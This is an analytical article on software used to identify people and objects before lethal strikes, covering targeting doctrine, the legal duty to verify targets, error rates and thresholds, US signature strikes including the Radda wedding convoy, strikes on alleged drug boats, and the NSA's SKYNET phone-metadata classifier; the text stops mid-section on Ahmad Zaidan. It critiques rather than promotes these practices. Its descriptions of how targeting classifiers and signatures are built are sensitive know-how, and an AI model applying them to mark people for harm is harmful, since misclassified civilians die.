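# Machine identification in lethal targeting

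## How a person or place becomes a target

Machine identification in lethal targeting is the use of software to establish who a person is, or what a building or vehicle is, before armed forces attack. The software may search phone records for people who behave like members of an armed group, compare a face with a stored photograph, or pick out vehicles in drone video. These tasks involve classification or matching. Classification means deciding whether a person or object belongs to a group that the law allows forces to attack, such as the fighters of a particular militia. Matching means deciding whether the person or object in view is a specific one that somebody has already chosen. Lawyers often call matching "identification", though in ordinary speech that word covers both.

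When software proposes targets and a person approves the strikes, it is hard to say who decided. Suppose an officer authorises the bombing of a house because a program has linked the man inside to an enemy unit. The officer or their superiors decided to attack enemy fighters, but the officer's belief that this man was a fighter came from the program. If the program had picked out the man next door, the same officer, applying the same rules with the same care, might well have approved a strike on his house instead.

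### From detection to strike

Armed forces follow written procedures for choosing and striking targets. The American version, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They apply both to targets planners listed in advance and to those they find during the day's operations.

In the find step, an aircraft's targeting pod or a special operations team detects something that might be worth attacking, and staff classify it as a potential target, non-target or unknown. In the fix step, operators turn more sensors on a potential target to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. This step mainly produces a "positive identification", which is based on the target's observed characteristics, such as its appearance or electronic emissions. In the track step, operators keep the target under observation. If they lose it,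 they will probably have to repeat the fix step.

No one decides to attack until the fourth step, which is confusingly named "target". Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch (2026) describes as official directives on when, where, how and against whom forces may use force. They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a weapon and obtain approval. In the engage step, the order goes to whoever will carry out the attack. The assessment that follows starts with whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, so a bomb that hits the wrong man passes that first check.

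Identification comes two steps before the decision. The Joint Chiefs list what the decision step receives, and the first item is a target already "identified, characterized, located, and prioritized". The staff then consider whether they may and should attack a target of this kind, mostly assuming that it has been identified correctly.

That is only a tendency. The steps can overlap and repeat. The Joint Chiefs also call for a second look, "combat identification", before the attack and throughout it, and military lawyers advise throughout the process. But the same doctrine allows shortcuts. When one aircraft can both detect and attack a target, finding and fixing may happen almost at once, and the approval process may be "much abbreviated". For targets planned in advance, the six steps serve mainly to confirm decisions that planners have already made, although they can still lead to a change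 or a cancellation.

### What the law requires

The central duty, which lawyers call target verification, is in Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and not a civilian or civilian object. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

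The United States is not a party to the treaty, as the legal site Lawfare noted in 2023, but it accepts something close to the second rule. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, which announced a July 2023 revision, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Much depends on the words "feasible" and "doubt", and neither has a numerical threshold. The treaty's drafters took "feasible" to mean practicable, in view of both humanitarian and military considerations. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, interprets this to mean that a check is feasible, and therefore compulsory, when the civilian lives it would spare outweigh its military drawbacks, such as slower operations or extra staff. On this reading, an army may sometimes lawfully skip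 a check that would have saved lives, provided that the attack still meets the minimum standards for distinguishing civilians from fighters and limiting civilian harm. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a former military legal adviser complained that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and could not say how much certainty would overcome the new presumption.

None of these rules requires the attacker to know anybody's name. In a war between states, any soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces. For wars against armed groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Civilian person* defines civilians as people who belong to neither the state's forces nor an organised armed group. A fighter in the group may therefore also be attacked because he is a member, whereas a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in the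 fighting. Fighters who have surrendered, or whose wounds have put them out of action, may not be attacked. Some armed forces formalise targeting by membership by declaring a whole group hostile. Their troops may then use deadly force against its members as soon as they have positively identified them.

Evidence that a person belongs to an armed force or group is very important in choosing targets. In a conventional war, a uniform is nearly always enough. Members of many armed groups don't wear uniforms, and some try to look like civilians, so the attacker has to infer membership from other evidence.

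### Where an identification can go wrong

Wolf divides target verification into stages to show where mistakes can enter. The scheme is analytical and does not describe how any particular army is organised. In an invented example, a government is fighting an armed group called the River Brigade, which wears no uniform and hides in a port city of half a million people.

In the first stage, commanders and their lawyers decide that active members of the Brigade are lawful targets. If they wrongly include the dockers' union whose hall the Brigade borrows for meetings, the government will kill civilians even if every later stage works perfectly. Wolf sees little sign that states use software for this stage or plan to.

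The government then has to choose a method. Soldiers could sort people at checkpoints, analysts could read files one by one, or a program could go through the city's data and propose names for analysts to confirm. The program is faster but may make more mistakes, though Wolf points out that this isn't inevitable with software. If it does make more mistakes, choosing a slower method is a precaution, and the government has to ask whether that precaution is feasible. In the example, the government chooses the program.

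The third stage is the choice of features, the signs the program will use to identify members. Sometimes the sign is what makes a person a target, such as carrying munitions for the group. More often it is a proxy, something that tends to go along with membership. Members of the River Brigade move about at night, change phones often and ring a number that belongs to a known commander. Each of these is weak evidence alone, because nurses on the late shift also move about at night and the commander's mother also rings him. Together they can be much stronger. In Wolf's illustration, someone who shows all ten features in a set has a 90 per cent chance of being a member. With nine, the chance falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it may be 70.

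Somebody then has to set a threshold, the score above which the system's output counts as a target. The choice trades one kind of mistake for another. A false positive is a person or object wrongly marked as a target, and a false negative is a real target that the system misses. Wolf imagines a profile so exact that 99 per cent of the people who fit it fully are members, but which only half of all members fit fully. If the government insists on a full fit, about one in a hundred of the people on its list will be there by mistake, and half the Brigade will escape notice. If it accepts a nine-tenths fit, it will find more of the Brigade and also put more nurses on the list. (In a large population with few fighters, even a small rate of error among civilians can fill a list with them.)

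The law does not specify how much doubt is too much, but a scoring system needs a numerical threshold. Whoever sets it therefore decides in practice how much doubt Article 50 allows, for everyone in the city and before any particular strike is considered. That person may be an engineer or an intelligence officer who never sees a strike request. In Wolf's view, the duty to verify applies here too, and it starts with measuring the error rate, because otherwise nobody can tell how much a further precaution would help. Halving an error rate of two in ten spares many more people than halving a rate of one in a hundred, so the law may well require more of an army whose program is less accurate.

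The fourth step is classification. The program runs over the data and proposes, say, a thousand names, which analysts confirm or reject. Wolf distinguishes two ways they might catch a false positive. They can look at some of the same data and ask whether the result seems right, or they can apply a test that the program has not already used. In the port city, they could check whether the man was abroad during the months when he was supposedly carrying messages for the Brigade. Retracing the program's whole calculation is seldom realistic in wartime. The second kind of check looks more promising because it brings in new information, but it helps little if the test would leave almost every civilian on the list.

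The last stage is matching and locating. The list holds names and phone numbers, but a strike requires a location. Somebody has to establish that the man now walking into a certain house is the man on the list, perhaps by comparing his face with a photograph or by following his phone. This stage also involves choosing methods, features and thresholds, and it can introduce new mistakes. For example, his brother may be carrying the phone.

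Military procedures generally do not separate classification from matching, and Wolf offers a likely reason. Soldiers who meet their targets face to face need only to classify the person in front of them if every member of a group is a lawful target, or only to match that person if they are looking for one commander. A program that sorts a whole population from records and then searches for the people it has flagged needs both.

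Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 names on the list belong to people with no part in the Brigade, and that matching finds the right person 95 times out of 100. If the government attacks once for each name, 50 strikes will hit a stranger. Of the 950 that reach the intended person, about 95 will kill someone who should never have been on the list, leaving 855 strikes on actual members. More than 14 per cent of the attacks will have gone wrong (assuming the strangers are civilians and the two kinds of error are unrelated), although neither step was wrong more than 10 per cent of the time. Better matching would make strikes more likely to reach the 100 people wrongly listed.

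Matching can also fail by itself. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because those responsible mistook it for another building. Wolf cites the case to argue that the duty to verify covers every stage, because otherwise careless matching could lawfully undo a careful legal judgement. Most examples in the legal literature concern only whether a thing is military or civilian, so this is partly Wolf's extension, but it is hard to see how the duty could protect anyone without it.

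### Support systems and autonomous weapons

The program in the port city is a decision-support system, which is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two. Autonomous weapons work only while a mission is under way, whereas decision-support systems can be used much earlier, when staff are drawing up target lists, and through to the assessment of damage.

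An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person accepts the result and acts on it. The safety of a decision-support system therefore depends on whether that person is able and willing to disagree with it.

The boundary between autonomous weapons and systems that leave the decision to a person is less firm than the definitions suggest. The American Patriot air-defence missile uses the same hardware in a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when a decision-support system produces proposals quickly and reviewers trust them too readily, the reviewers may end up as passive approvers, and the system then works in practice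 as an autonomous weapon. Part of the danger is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

### The claim and its rival

The cases have to test the claim that identification often determines who dies before anyone approves the release of a weapon. The claim has some support because approval comes after identification in the targeting cycle, and the reviewer may know little about the target beyond what the system has supplied.

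*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. The Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software, helped them do this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely did what its programmers intended and that the people behind it may be unable to keep up. Critics made much the same complaint at a Washington hearing that September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

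A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on each target. According to the Joint Chiefs, regional commands keep databases and folders of possible targets long before a war. Some of the targets in Iran may have been studied for years, and some of that study may have been out of date.

The main rival view is that commanders, rules of engagement and human intelligence still determine the targets. People choose which groups to fight and set the thresholds. Staff check each target against the law and the commander's guidance, and can refuse it. Israel has made this argument about its own systems. Wolf summarizes the argument as saying that one should look at the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets just as they would without AI. If so, software adds candidates to the list but does not change who decides.

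The rival view has two weaknesses. First, some of the evidence people cite for it is advice. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) maintains that the technology does not reduce the need for human judgement, and the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that anyone is exercising that judgement. Second, the view relies on institutions that governments can weaken. Human Rights Watch reported in March 2026 that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had removed senior military lawyers and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch is a campaigning organisation and a critic of the administration, but if its account is right, the human checks in the American system were weaker at the start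 of the Iran war than the written doctrine implies.

A high approval rate would not show which of the two views is right, because reviewers may be approving proposals without proper scrutiny, or the proposals may be good. A more useful measure is the detection rate, Wolf's term for the share of false positives that reviewers catch. A high rate means that reviewers stop many of the system's errors, while a rate close to zero means that the outcome is settled when the system marks someone as a target, regardless of who approves it afterwards. Calculating the rate requires knowing which of the people marked as targets were civilians, which is often difficult to establish after an air strike.

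## Signature strikes: killing people whose names are not known

In a signature strike, the attackers choose people for their behaviour or circumstances without knowing their names. In a named-person strike, often called a personality strike, they look for an individual they have already chosen, as the United States did before killing the cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen in 2011. A named-person strike therefore depends on matching someone to a known individual, while a signature strike needs only classification. For example, the attackers may treat the men in a truck as militants if the men behave the way the attackers expect militants to behave.

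If a strike on a named person kills someone else, the intended target may later turn up alive and expose the mistake. A signature strike has no named target, so discovering a mistake requires finding out who the dead were, often in places that few outsiders can reach.

### Pakistan, then Yemen

American signature strikes began in early 2008, under President George W. Bush. *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012), an essay on the geographer Derek Gregory's blog Geographical Imaginations, quotes a *New York Times* report in which unnamed American and Pakistani officials described new rules for Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border. Until then, American operators had to confirm a suspected militant leader's identity before attacking. Under the new rules, they could hit a convoy that looked like those of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run if they judged the risk to civilians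 to be low.

Barack Obama inherited the practice and at first disliked it. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity but did not necessarily know who they were. "That's not good enough for me," Obama replied. He let the strikes continue, and they became more frequent. In April 2012 he allowed the CIA and the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the military's most secret units, to carry them out in Yemen as well.

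The government published no tally, so estimates of how common these strikes were rest on fragmentary evidence. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012), called them the vast majority of American drone attacks and cited two figures. Reuters reported in 2010 that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008, about 40 people, were leaders or organisers of middle rank or above. The CIA may have known the names of some of the other 460, but it is hard to believe that it had hunted down hundreds of foot soldiers one by one. The second figure came from an American official, who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had. Supporters could fairly take this as a sign that the signatures identified the right groups, but it doesn't show how many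 other people died for each wanted man killed.

### What counted as a signature

The government has not made its list of signatures public. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected examples that officials, most of them unnamed, had given to reporters. For Pakistan, they included training camps, travel in or out of a known al-Qaeda compound, large groups of armed men, and a compound where unknown people were building a car bomb. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, mentioned armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan, gave the broadest version: "The definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40."

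These signs vary widely in strength. Assembling a car bomb is a hostile act whoever does it, whereas Munter's definition would cover much of the adult male population of any village. He may have been exaggerating out of frustration, and the other officials described something narrower. Most of the other signs are proxies, and their reliability depends on how many civilians in the same area do the same things. Where ordinary men carry rifles and travel together by truck, a group of armed men in trucks is weak evidence that they are militants.

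Officials described stricter rules for Yemen. A strike there required clear signs that an al-Qaeda leader was present or that people were plotting against Americans, and was not supposed to target foot soldiers fighting the Yemeni government. But according to experts cited by ProPublica, some of the strikes appeared to target local militants.

Machines collected and processed much of the information before anyone compared people with a signature. Drones filmed compounds and roads for days, other equipment intercepted calls, and software plotted people's movements and contacts. The result was what the military calls a "pattern of life", a record of where people go, when, and whom they meet. In most accounts from these years, analysts and drone crews interpreted this information, deciding that a gathering was a training session or that a truck was carrying fighters. The software's contribution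 may have varied. In a lawsuit over a strike in Yemen (FindLaw reproduces the appeal ruling), relatives of two dead men, Salem and Waleed, alleged that the attackers had picked an unidentified target from a pattern in metadata, meaning records of communications without their content. The courts dismissed the case without testing that claim. The next section covers the use of software to search phone records for suspects.

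People could badly misread a scene without using a program to interpret it. In 2010 an American Predator drone followed three vehicles down a mountain road in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, several miles from a Special Forces unit that was about to search a village. The crew sat in Nevada, and image analysts in Florida watched the same video. Geographical Imaginations, drawing on the military's own investigation, reports that the crew interpreted each thing they saw as a sign of threat. Two SUVs and a pickup became a "convoy", cylindrical objects became rifles, and adolescents became "military-aged males". When the travellers stopped to pray, the crew took that as a sign that they were Taliban. After about three hours, two helicopters attacked and killed at least 23 people. The crew recognised women and children among them only after the smoke cleared.

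This was in a war zone, with ground troops nearby, so it is not a typical signature strike, but the interpretation worked in the same way. Whoever wrote the signature had already decided which kinds of people could be targeted, and the crew and analysts then decided who fitted it. An officer asked to approve the attack could still refuse, for example because of a crowded market nearby. But the officer had little except the crew's description to judge whether the travellers were fighters, and that description already used words that implied a threat.

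A *New York Times* report, based on accounts from several administration officials and quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes*, said the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Officials defended this by saying it was simple logic that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a top al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. But in cases of doubt, the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian. If the report is right, this method hid false positives, because a wrongly killed man of 30 was recorded as a success unless somebody investigated him. Low official counts of civilian deaths from this period are therefore weak evidence that the signatures worked.

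### Heller's test and the case for the defence

In a 2013 lecture reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller said that a signature strike is lawful only if it meets two conditions. The signature must be legally sufficient, meaning that anyone who shows it is a lawful target, and the attackers must have had sufficient evidence that the people they killed were showing it.

Whether a signature is enough to make someone a lawful target can be decided once, before any strike that uses it. Heller counted at least 14 signatures and considered two of them sufficient, transporting weapons and being at a known al-Qaeda compound. He did not think being armed was enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed, and he held that a compound with mainly civilian uses is a target only while it is being used for military purposes.

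He thought three signatures could never justify a strike: being a male of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, "consorting" with known militants, and travelling by truck with a group of armed men through territory that al-Qaeda controlled. Each would fit many civilians. The second, for example, would cover a militant's brother and the man who sells him bread.

Under the last signature he discussed, "facilitating terrorist activity", whether someone was a target depended on what the government meant by the phrase. Guiding fighters, gathering military intelligence in enemy territory or supplying ammunition during the fighting would make someone a target. Recruiting, spreading propaganda, raising money or giving fighters food and lodging would not, because these activities sustain a war without being part of the fighting.

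The evidential question arises anew with each strike, and Heller was pessimistic about the answers. International law sets no agreed level of certainty, and the United States kept both its signatures and its evidence secret. To confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts need to follow them over time and draw on intercepted calls and human informants. Yet most targets were low- or middle-ranking, the people least likely to receive such intensive surveillance, and many lived where informants and intercepts were scarce. The Uruzgan crew's mistake over the rifles shows how a strike based on a sound signature can fail on the evidence. If the cylinders had been weapons on their way to the Taliban, the attack might have satisfied both tests.

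Heller also objected to the American government's legal argument. Attorney General Eric Holder said in a March 2012 speech, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes*, that the country was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and also had an inherent right of self-defence. Heller replied that self-defence can justify sending a missile into another state's territory but does not settle whether a particular person there may be killed. That depends on the law of war during an armed conflict, and otherwise on human rights law, which is much stricter. He concluded that most signature strikes permitted by the law of war would be unlawful under human rights law.

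Defenders of signature strikes start from a point Heller accepts, that the law of war does not require attackers to know their targets' names. *I Might Need You To Kill* (2013), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that the trouble lies instead in deciding which behaviour should make someone a target, and in enemies who deliberately pass as civilians.

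This seems right as far as it goes. A law that required names would make it nearly impossible to fight an irregular army, and would reward fighters for hiding among civilians. The essay also asks what would replace signature strikes. Ground raids kill civilians too, as one into Pakistan did in 2008, and raids that leave the militants in control of an area give its people little reason to help with better intelligence. It quotes a rare open defender, the former CIA official Philip Mudd, who wrote that militants dreaded the strikes and tore their own organisations apart looking for informers. (Some of those whom militants executed as informers may have been nothing of the kind, a cost that Mudd's argument leaves out.)

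But the argument supports only signatures that reliably pick out fighters, which the essay concedes is difficult. It says it is very hard to tell whether a person is working for a hostile group without several types of intelligence gathered over a long period. It adds that the latest leaked description, "groups of unidentified armed men presumed to be extremists", gives little indication of how strict the test was in a heavily armed region.

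### Obama's rules and the convoy near Radda

In May 2013 Obama adopted written rules for using force against terrorist suspects in places such as Yemen, outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) stayed secret until 2016, when a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union forced the government to release a redacted version. According to UPR (2016), a Utah public radio station, the conditions included near certainty that the target was present and that non-combatants would not be injured or killed, and an assessment that capture was not feasible. Obama also said publicly that the target had to pose a "continuing and imminent threat to the American people".

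The first condition could be met without knowing the target's name. The target could be an identified high-value terrorist "or other lawful terrorist target", so an official could be nearly certain that a lawful target was present because a group fitted an approved signature. The department that nominated a target also made the first judgement about whether it was lawful.

Seven months later, on 12 December 2013, an American drone fired four Hellfire missiles at a line of vehicles outside Radda, a provincial town in central Yemen. The fullest account is Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014), which draws on interviews with more than 25 people, including eight relatives of the dead or wounded, two of whom had seen the strike. The researchers did not visit the site because of security concerns, so they worked from testimony, photographs and video.

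After a wedding lunch at the home of the bride's parents, 50 to 60 people set off in 11 vehicles to take the bride to the groom's village, 35 kilometres away along a mountain road. A drone crew would have seen a long column of cars and pickups in an area where al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, often attacked government troops. Nearly all the travellers were adult men, and a Yemeni government source said that many carried military assault rifles. This is normal at a Yemeni wedding, where men and women celebrate separately, the men escort the bride, and in tribal areas they bring rifles and fire them in celebration.

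About halfway, the procession stopped to wait for a car with a flat tyre. Abdullah al-Tisi, a local sheikh who was driving one of the vehicles, said the drone grew louder and three or four men jumped out of the fourth vehicle, a Toyota Hilux pickup, and ran. At about 4.30 p.m. one of four missiles hit the Hilux. The others landed close by and sent shrapnel through four more vehicles. The strike killed twelve men, including a son of the groom and al-Tisi's son, and wounded at least 15 people. Relatives said most of the dead herded sheep, grew the stimulant leaf qat or worked as migrant labourers in Saudi Arabia.

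American officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the target was Shawqi al-Badani, whom they described as the ringleader of a plot that had closed American diplomatic posts that August. They said he had been wounded but had escaped. By their account, Radda was a named-person strike. Two Yemeni officials also said al-Badani was in the Hilux. The relatives and witnesses who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that he was not there, that they did not know him and that only close family had attended. Some witnesses told the journalist Iona Craig that another wanted man, a local militant called Nasr al-Hotami, had been in the truck. Al-Hotami was accused of attacks on Yemeni forces, but Craig found no link between him and any attack on the United States.

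If Craig's witnesses were right, the attackers may have been correct that a militant was in the Hilux but wrong about which militant it was. They would have made a matching error, while their classification would have been accurate for one truck. Even so, none of the 12 dead was al-Badani or al-Hotami, and nobody has publicly named a member of al-Qaeda among them.

The official accounts contradict each other. Yemen's state news agency first announced that the strike had hit a car belonging to an al-Qaeda leader and carrying "many terrorist members". The next day the provincial governor and a general met the families, called the killings a mistake and apologised. They handed over 34 million rials, nearly $159,000, and 101 Kalashnikov rifles, a tribal gesture of apology. The World's *Six months later, no one knows exactly who died* (2014) gives higher figures from the reporter Gregory Johnsen,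 about $800,000 and 105 rifles, which may include later payments. Johnsen suspected, without firm proof, that the money came from the United States, which still called the dead men militants.

American agencies disagreed as well. JSOC, which carried out the strike, insisted that everyone killed or wounded was an al-Qaeda militant. According to two unnamed US officials cited by the Star Tribune, the CIA told JSOC before the attack that it lacked confidence in the intelligence, and afterwards judged that some victims may have been villagers. The National Counterterrorism Center, which pools intelligence from several agencies, found the evidence inconclusive. All three had access to the same kinds of material: aerial video, intercepted communications and tips from Yemenis.

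If the two officials were right, the CIA's outside check raised doubts about the identification and JSOC fired anyway. Those doubts give some support to those who say that human judgement remains in charge, since people weighed the identification rather than simply accepting it. The strike also shows how little a good reviewer achieves when the people who control the weapon can overrule them.

PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reported that officials said only members of al-Qaeda had died, but refused to release details of two American investigations. According to Johnsen, the investigators relied almost entirely on JSOC's footage and intelligence and could not visit the scene or interview survivors. They were checking the identification against the same evidence that had produced it. Aerial footage could confirm that armed men had travelled in a column,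 but not whether they were wedding guests.

Human Rights Watch concluded that the convoy was a wedding procession that may have included some members of al-Qaeda, and that some, if not all, of the dead and wounded were civilians. Relatives had reason to deny any connection with militants, but the apology, the payments and the CIA's doubts all support this cautious finding. Abd al-Salam Muhammad, a Yemeni security analyst, also noted that the families displayed the bodies in the provincial capital, which they would not have done with known al-Qaeda members.

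The strike looks bad under Obama's rules even on the American account. Al-Badani may have been in the convoy, but it is hard to see how anyone could have been nearly certain that missiles fired at several vehicles full of people would kill no civilians. JSOC could meet that condition only by classifying everyone nearby as a militant. So although the strike targeted a named man, JSOC still relied on the behaviour and company of an unnamed group to decide whether the people it killed were militants. Yemen demanded that JSOC stop its drone strikes in the country but let the CIA continue its own.

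### The rules after Obama

President Donald Trump replaced Obama's guidance in 2017 with rules that applied to counterterrorism operations "wherever" the United States conducted them abroad (White House, 2017). The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that the plans for some countries still required near certainty that no women or children would die, but only "reasonable certainty" that no civilian men would. The lower standard applied to civilian men, whom signatures were already most likely to mark as fighters.

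Joe Biden tightened the rules in October 2022. According to Kokotakis (2023) in Lawfare, drone operators again needed near certainty that they would harm no civilians, and also the president's permission to strike suspected militants outside conventional war zones, which then meant anywhere except Iraq and Syria. According to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored the rules from his first term.

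Much of the argument over these changes has been about who must approve a strike. For strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, commanders needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, according to CBS News. Requiring more approvals gives more people a chance to object and slows the process, which may save lives. It does less to catch a wrong identification if all seven people are reading the same file.

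### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

Since September 2025 the United States has used a similar method at sea. It has destroyed boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs, and has killed most of the people aboard without naming them. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) counted the attack of 30 November 2026 as the 73rd that the government had disclosed. After another strike killed two people on 5 December, CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026) put the death toll at 248 or more. The news agency UPI's count after the November strike was three higher than the Associated Press's, which would make the total at least 251.

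After a classified briefing at the end of October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee and a critic of the strikes, said Pentagon officials had told lawmakers that they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat before striking it. They needed only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate. This is one side's summary of a secret briefing, but it fits the government's practice of announcing deaths without names.

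A connection with an "affiliate" of a designated organisation could be much looser than the membership or direct participation in fighting that the law of war requires. A fisherman whom a gang has paid to steer for one night might have such a connection, as might a passenger who needed a lift. The designation is an act of American domestic law and does not make a group a party to an armed conflict, let alone make everyone who does business with it a fighter.

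Southern Command, which directs American military operations in Latin America and the Caribbean, justifies the strikes in nearly identical words each time. According to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026), the command said the boat it hit on 5 December was on established trafficking routes and "confirmed intelligence" showed its "active involvement in narco-trafficking". It called the two people killed "narco-terrorists". After the November strike, it gave no names, nationalities or exact location. The Associated Press says the administration has offered little evidence for its claims.

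Even if the intelligence were right every time and each boat were full of cocaine, that would answer Heller's evidential question but not the legal one. Moving drugs is a crime, and the proceeds may pay for violence, but Heller listed financing among the activities that do not make a person a target. Similarly, a Yemeni official described some of the people killed at Radda as smugglers and arms dealers, and Human Rights Watch said that even if that were true, it would not have made them lawful targets. The administration answers that it is in an armed conflict with the cartels, as it told Congress in October 2025. If it is not, human rights law applies, and a state may kill a suspected smuggler only to stop an imminent threat to life.

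The phrase "confirmed intelligence" also leaves open how the military finds the boats, whether software selects any of the targets, and who confirms the result. The intelligence could be an informant's tip, an intercepted call, a radar track or an alert from a program that flags unusual routes. A lawsuit may eventually reveal more. The ACLU lists *Burnley v. U.S.*, a suit over the strike of 14 October 2025, among its cases. Its earlier suit over Obama's rules led to the release of their text three years after they took effect.

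## SKYNET: finding suspects in phone records

In most accounts of signature strikes, analysts and drone crews decided who fitted the pattern. By 2012 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was testing software that could similarly classify tens of millions of mobile phones in Pakistan. The agency named the program SKYNET, which is also the name of the military computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

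Nearly everything public about SKYNET comes from two sets of slides that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and the news site The Intercept (2015) published. The more detailed set, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dates from June 2012 and describes an experiment in finding couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It includes detailed test results but almost nothing about how anyone used them.

### What a courier's phone looks like

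The program used bulk call records, which the NSA obtained from Pakistan's main phone companies. This metadata shows which phones were in contact and when, and which mast each phone was using, but not what people said. A few weeks of records are enough to trace a phone's movements.

In the second set of slides, analysts used a rough outline of a courier's route to ask who had gone from Peshawar, near the tribal areas, to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and whom they had called on arriving. They also listed possible signs of avoiding surveillance, such as swapping SIM cards or handsets, often switching the phone off, or only ever receiving calls. All of this behaviour can have ordinary explanations. A cloth merchant may go to Lahore every month, and people who are short of money often wait for others to ring them.

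In the June 2012 experiment, analysts tried machine learning instead of hand-written questions. They started with seven phones that they believed belonged to couriers and looked for others used in similar ways. They searched about 55 million "selectors" (the agency's word for identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Press reports often described these as 55 million people, but one person may have several SIM cards. The search did not follow chains of calls from the seven phones, so a phone could score highly without ever having been in contact with any of them.

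For each phone, the software calculated 80 features of travel and use, such as the number of different masts the phone had connected to and the number of calls it received each day. The analysts first averaged the known couriers' features into a single profile and ranked other phones by how closely they matched it. Even the better version of this method flagged 20 per cent of ordinary phones when the threshold was low enough to catch half of the couriers.

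They then tried a random forest, which is made up of decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might check whether a phone had used more than 40 masts in a month, then whether it made fewer than two calls a day, and label the phones that passed both tests as couriers' phones (these numbers are invented). The software looks for the questions that best separate the couriers from everyone else in its examples. A single tree tends to learn the quirks of its examples, so a random forest uses many trees, each built from a random sample of the examples and a random choice of features. The share of trees that label a phone as a courier's can then serve as its score.

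The analysts had only seven couriers, too few to set some aside for testing. They trained the forest on six of them and a random sample of 100,000 Pakistani phones, whose owners they assumed were innocent, and then scored the seventh. They repeated this, leaving out a different courier each time. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the forest flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary phones.

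To get more examples, the analysts searched the agency's own reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers that showed "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these to the training data cut the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent. But the analysts had picked the new examples for travel that already looked suspicious to them, so the forest may have become better at reproducing their suspicions without becoming better at finding couriers.

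Finally, the analysts scored all 55 million selectors. The NSA already had 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors under surveillance, whereas a random 500 would be expected to include fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, but called the results preliminary.

The result shows that the scores were far from random, but people can be under surveillance without being couriers. The comparison with chance implies that the agency was already monitoring something like 70,000 phones in Pakistan, if the figure covers the same 55 million. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

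### Ahmad Zaidan

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, a Syrian who ran Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau. They labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

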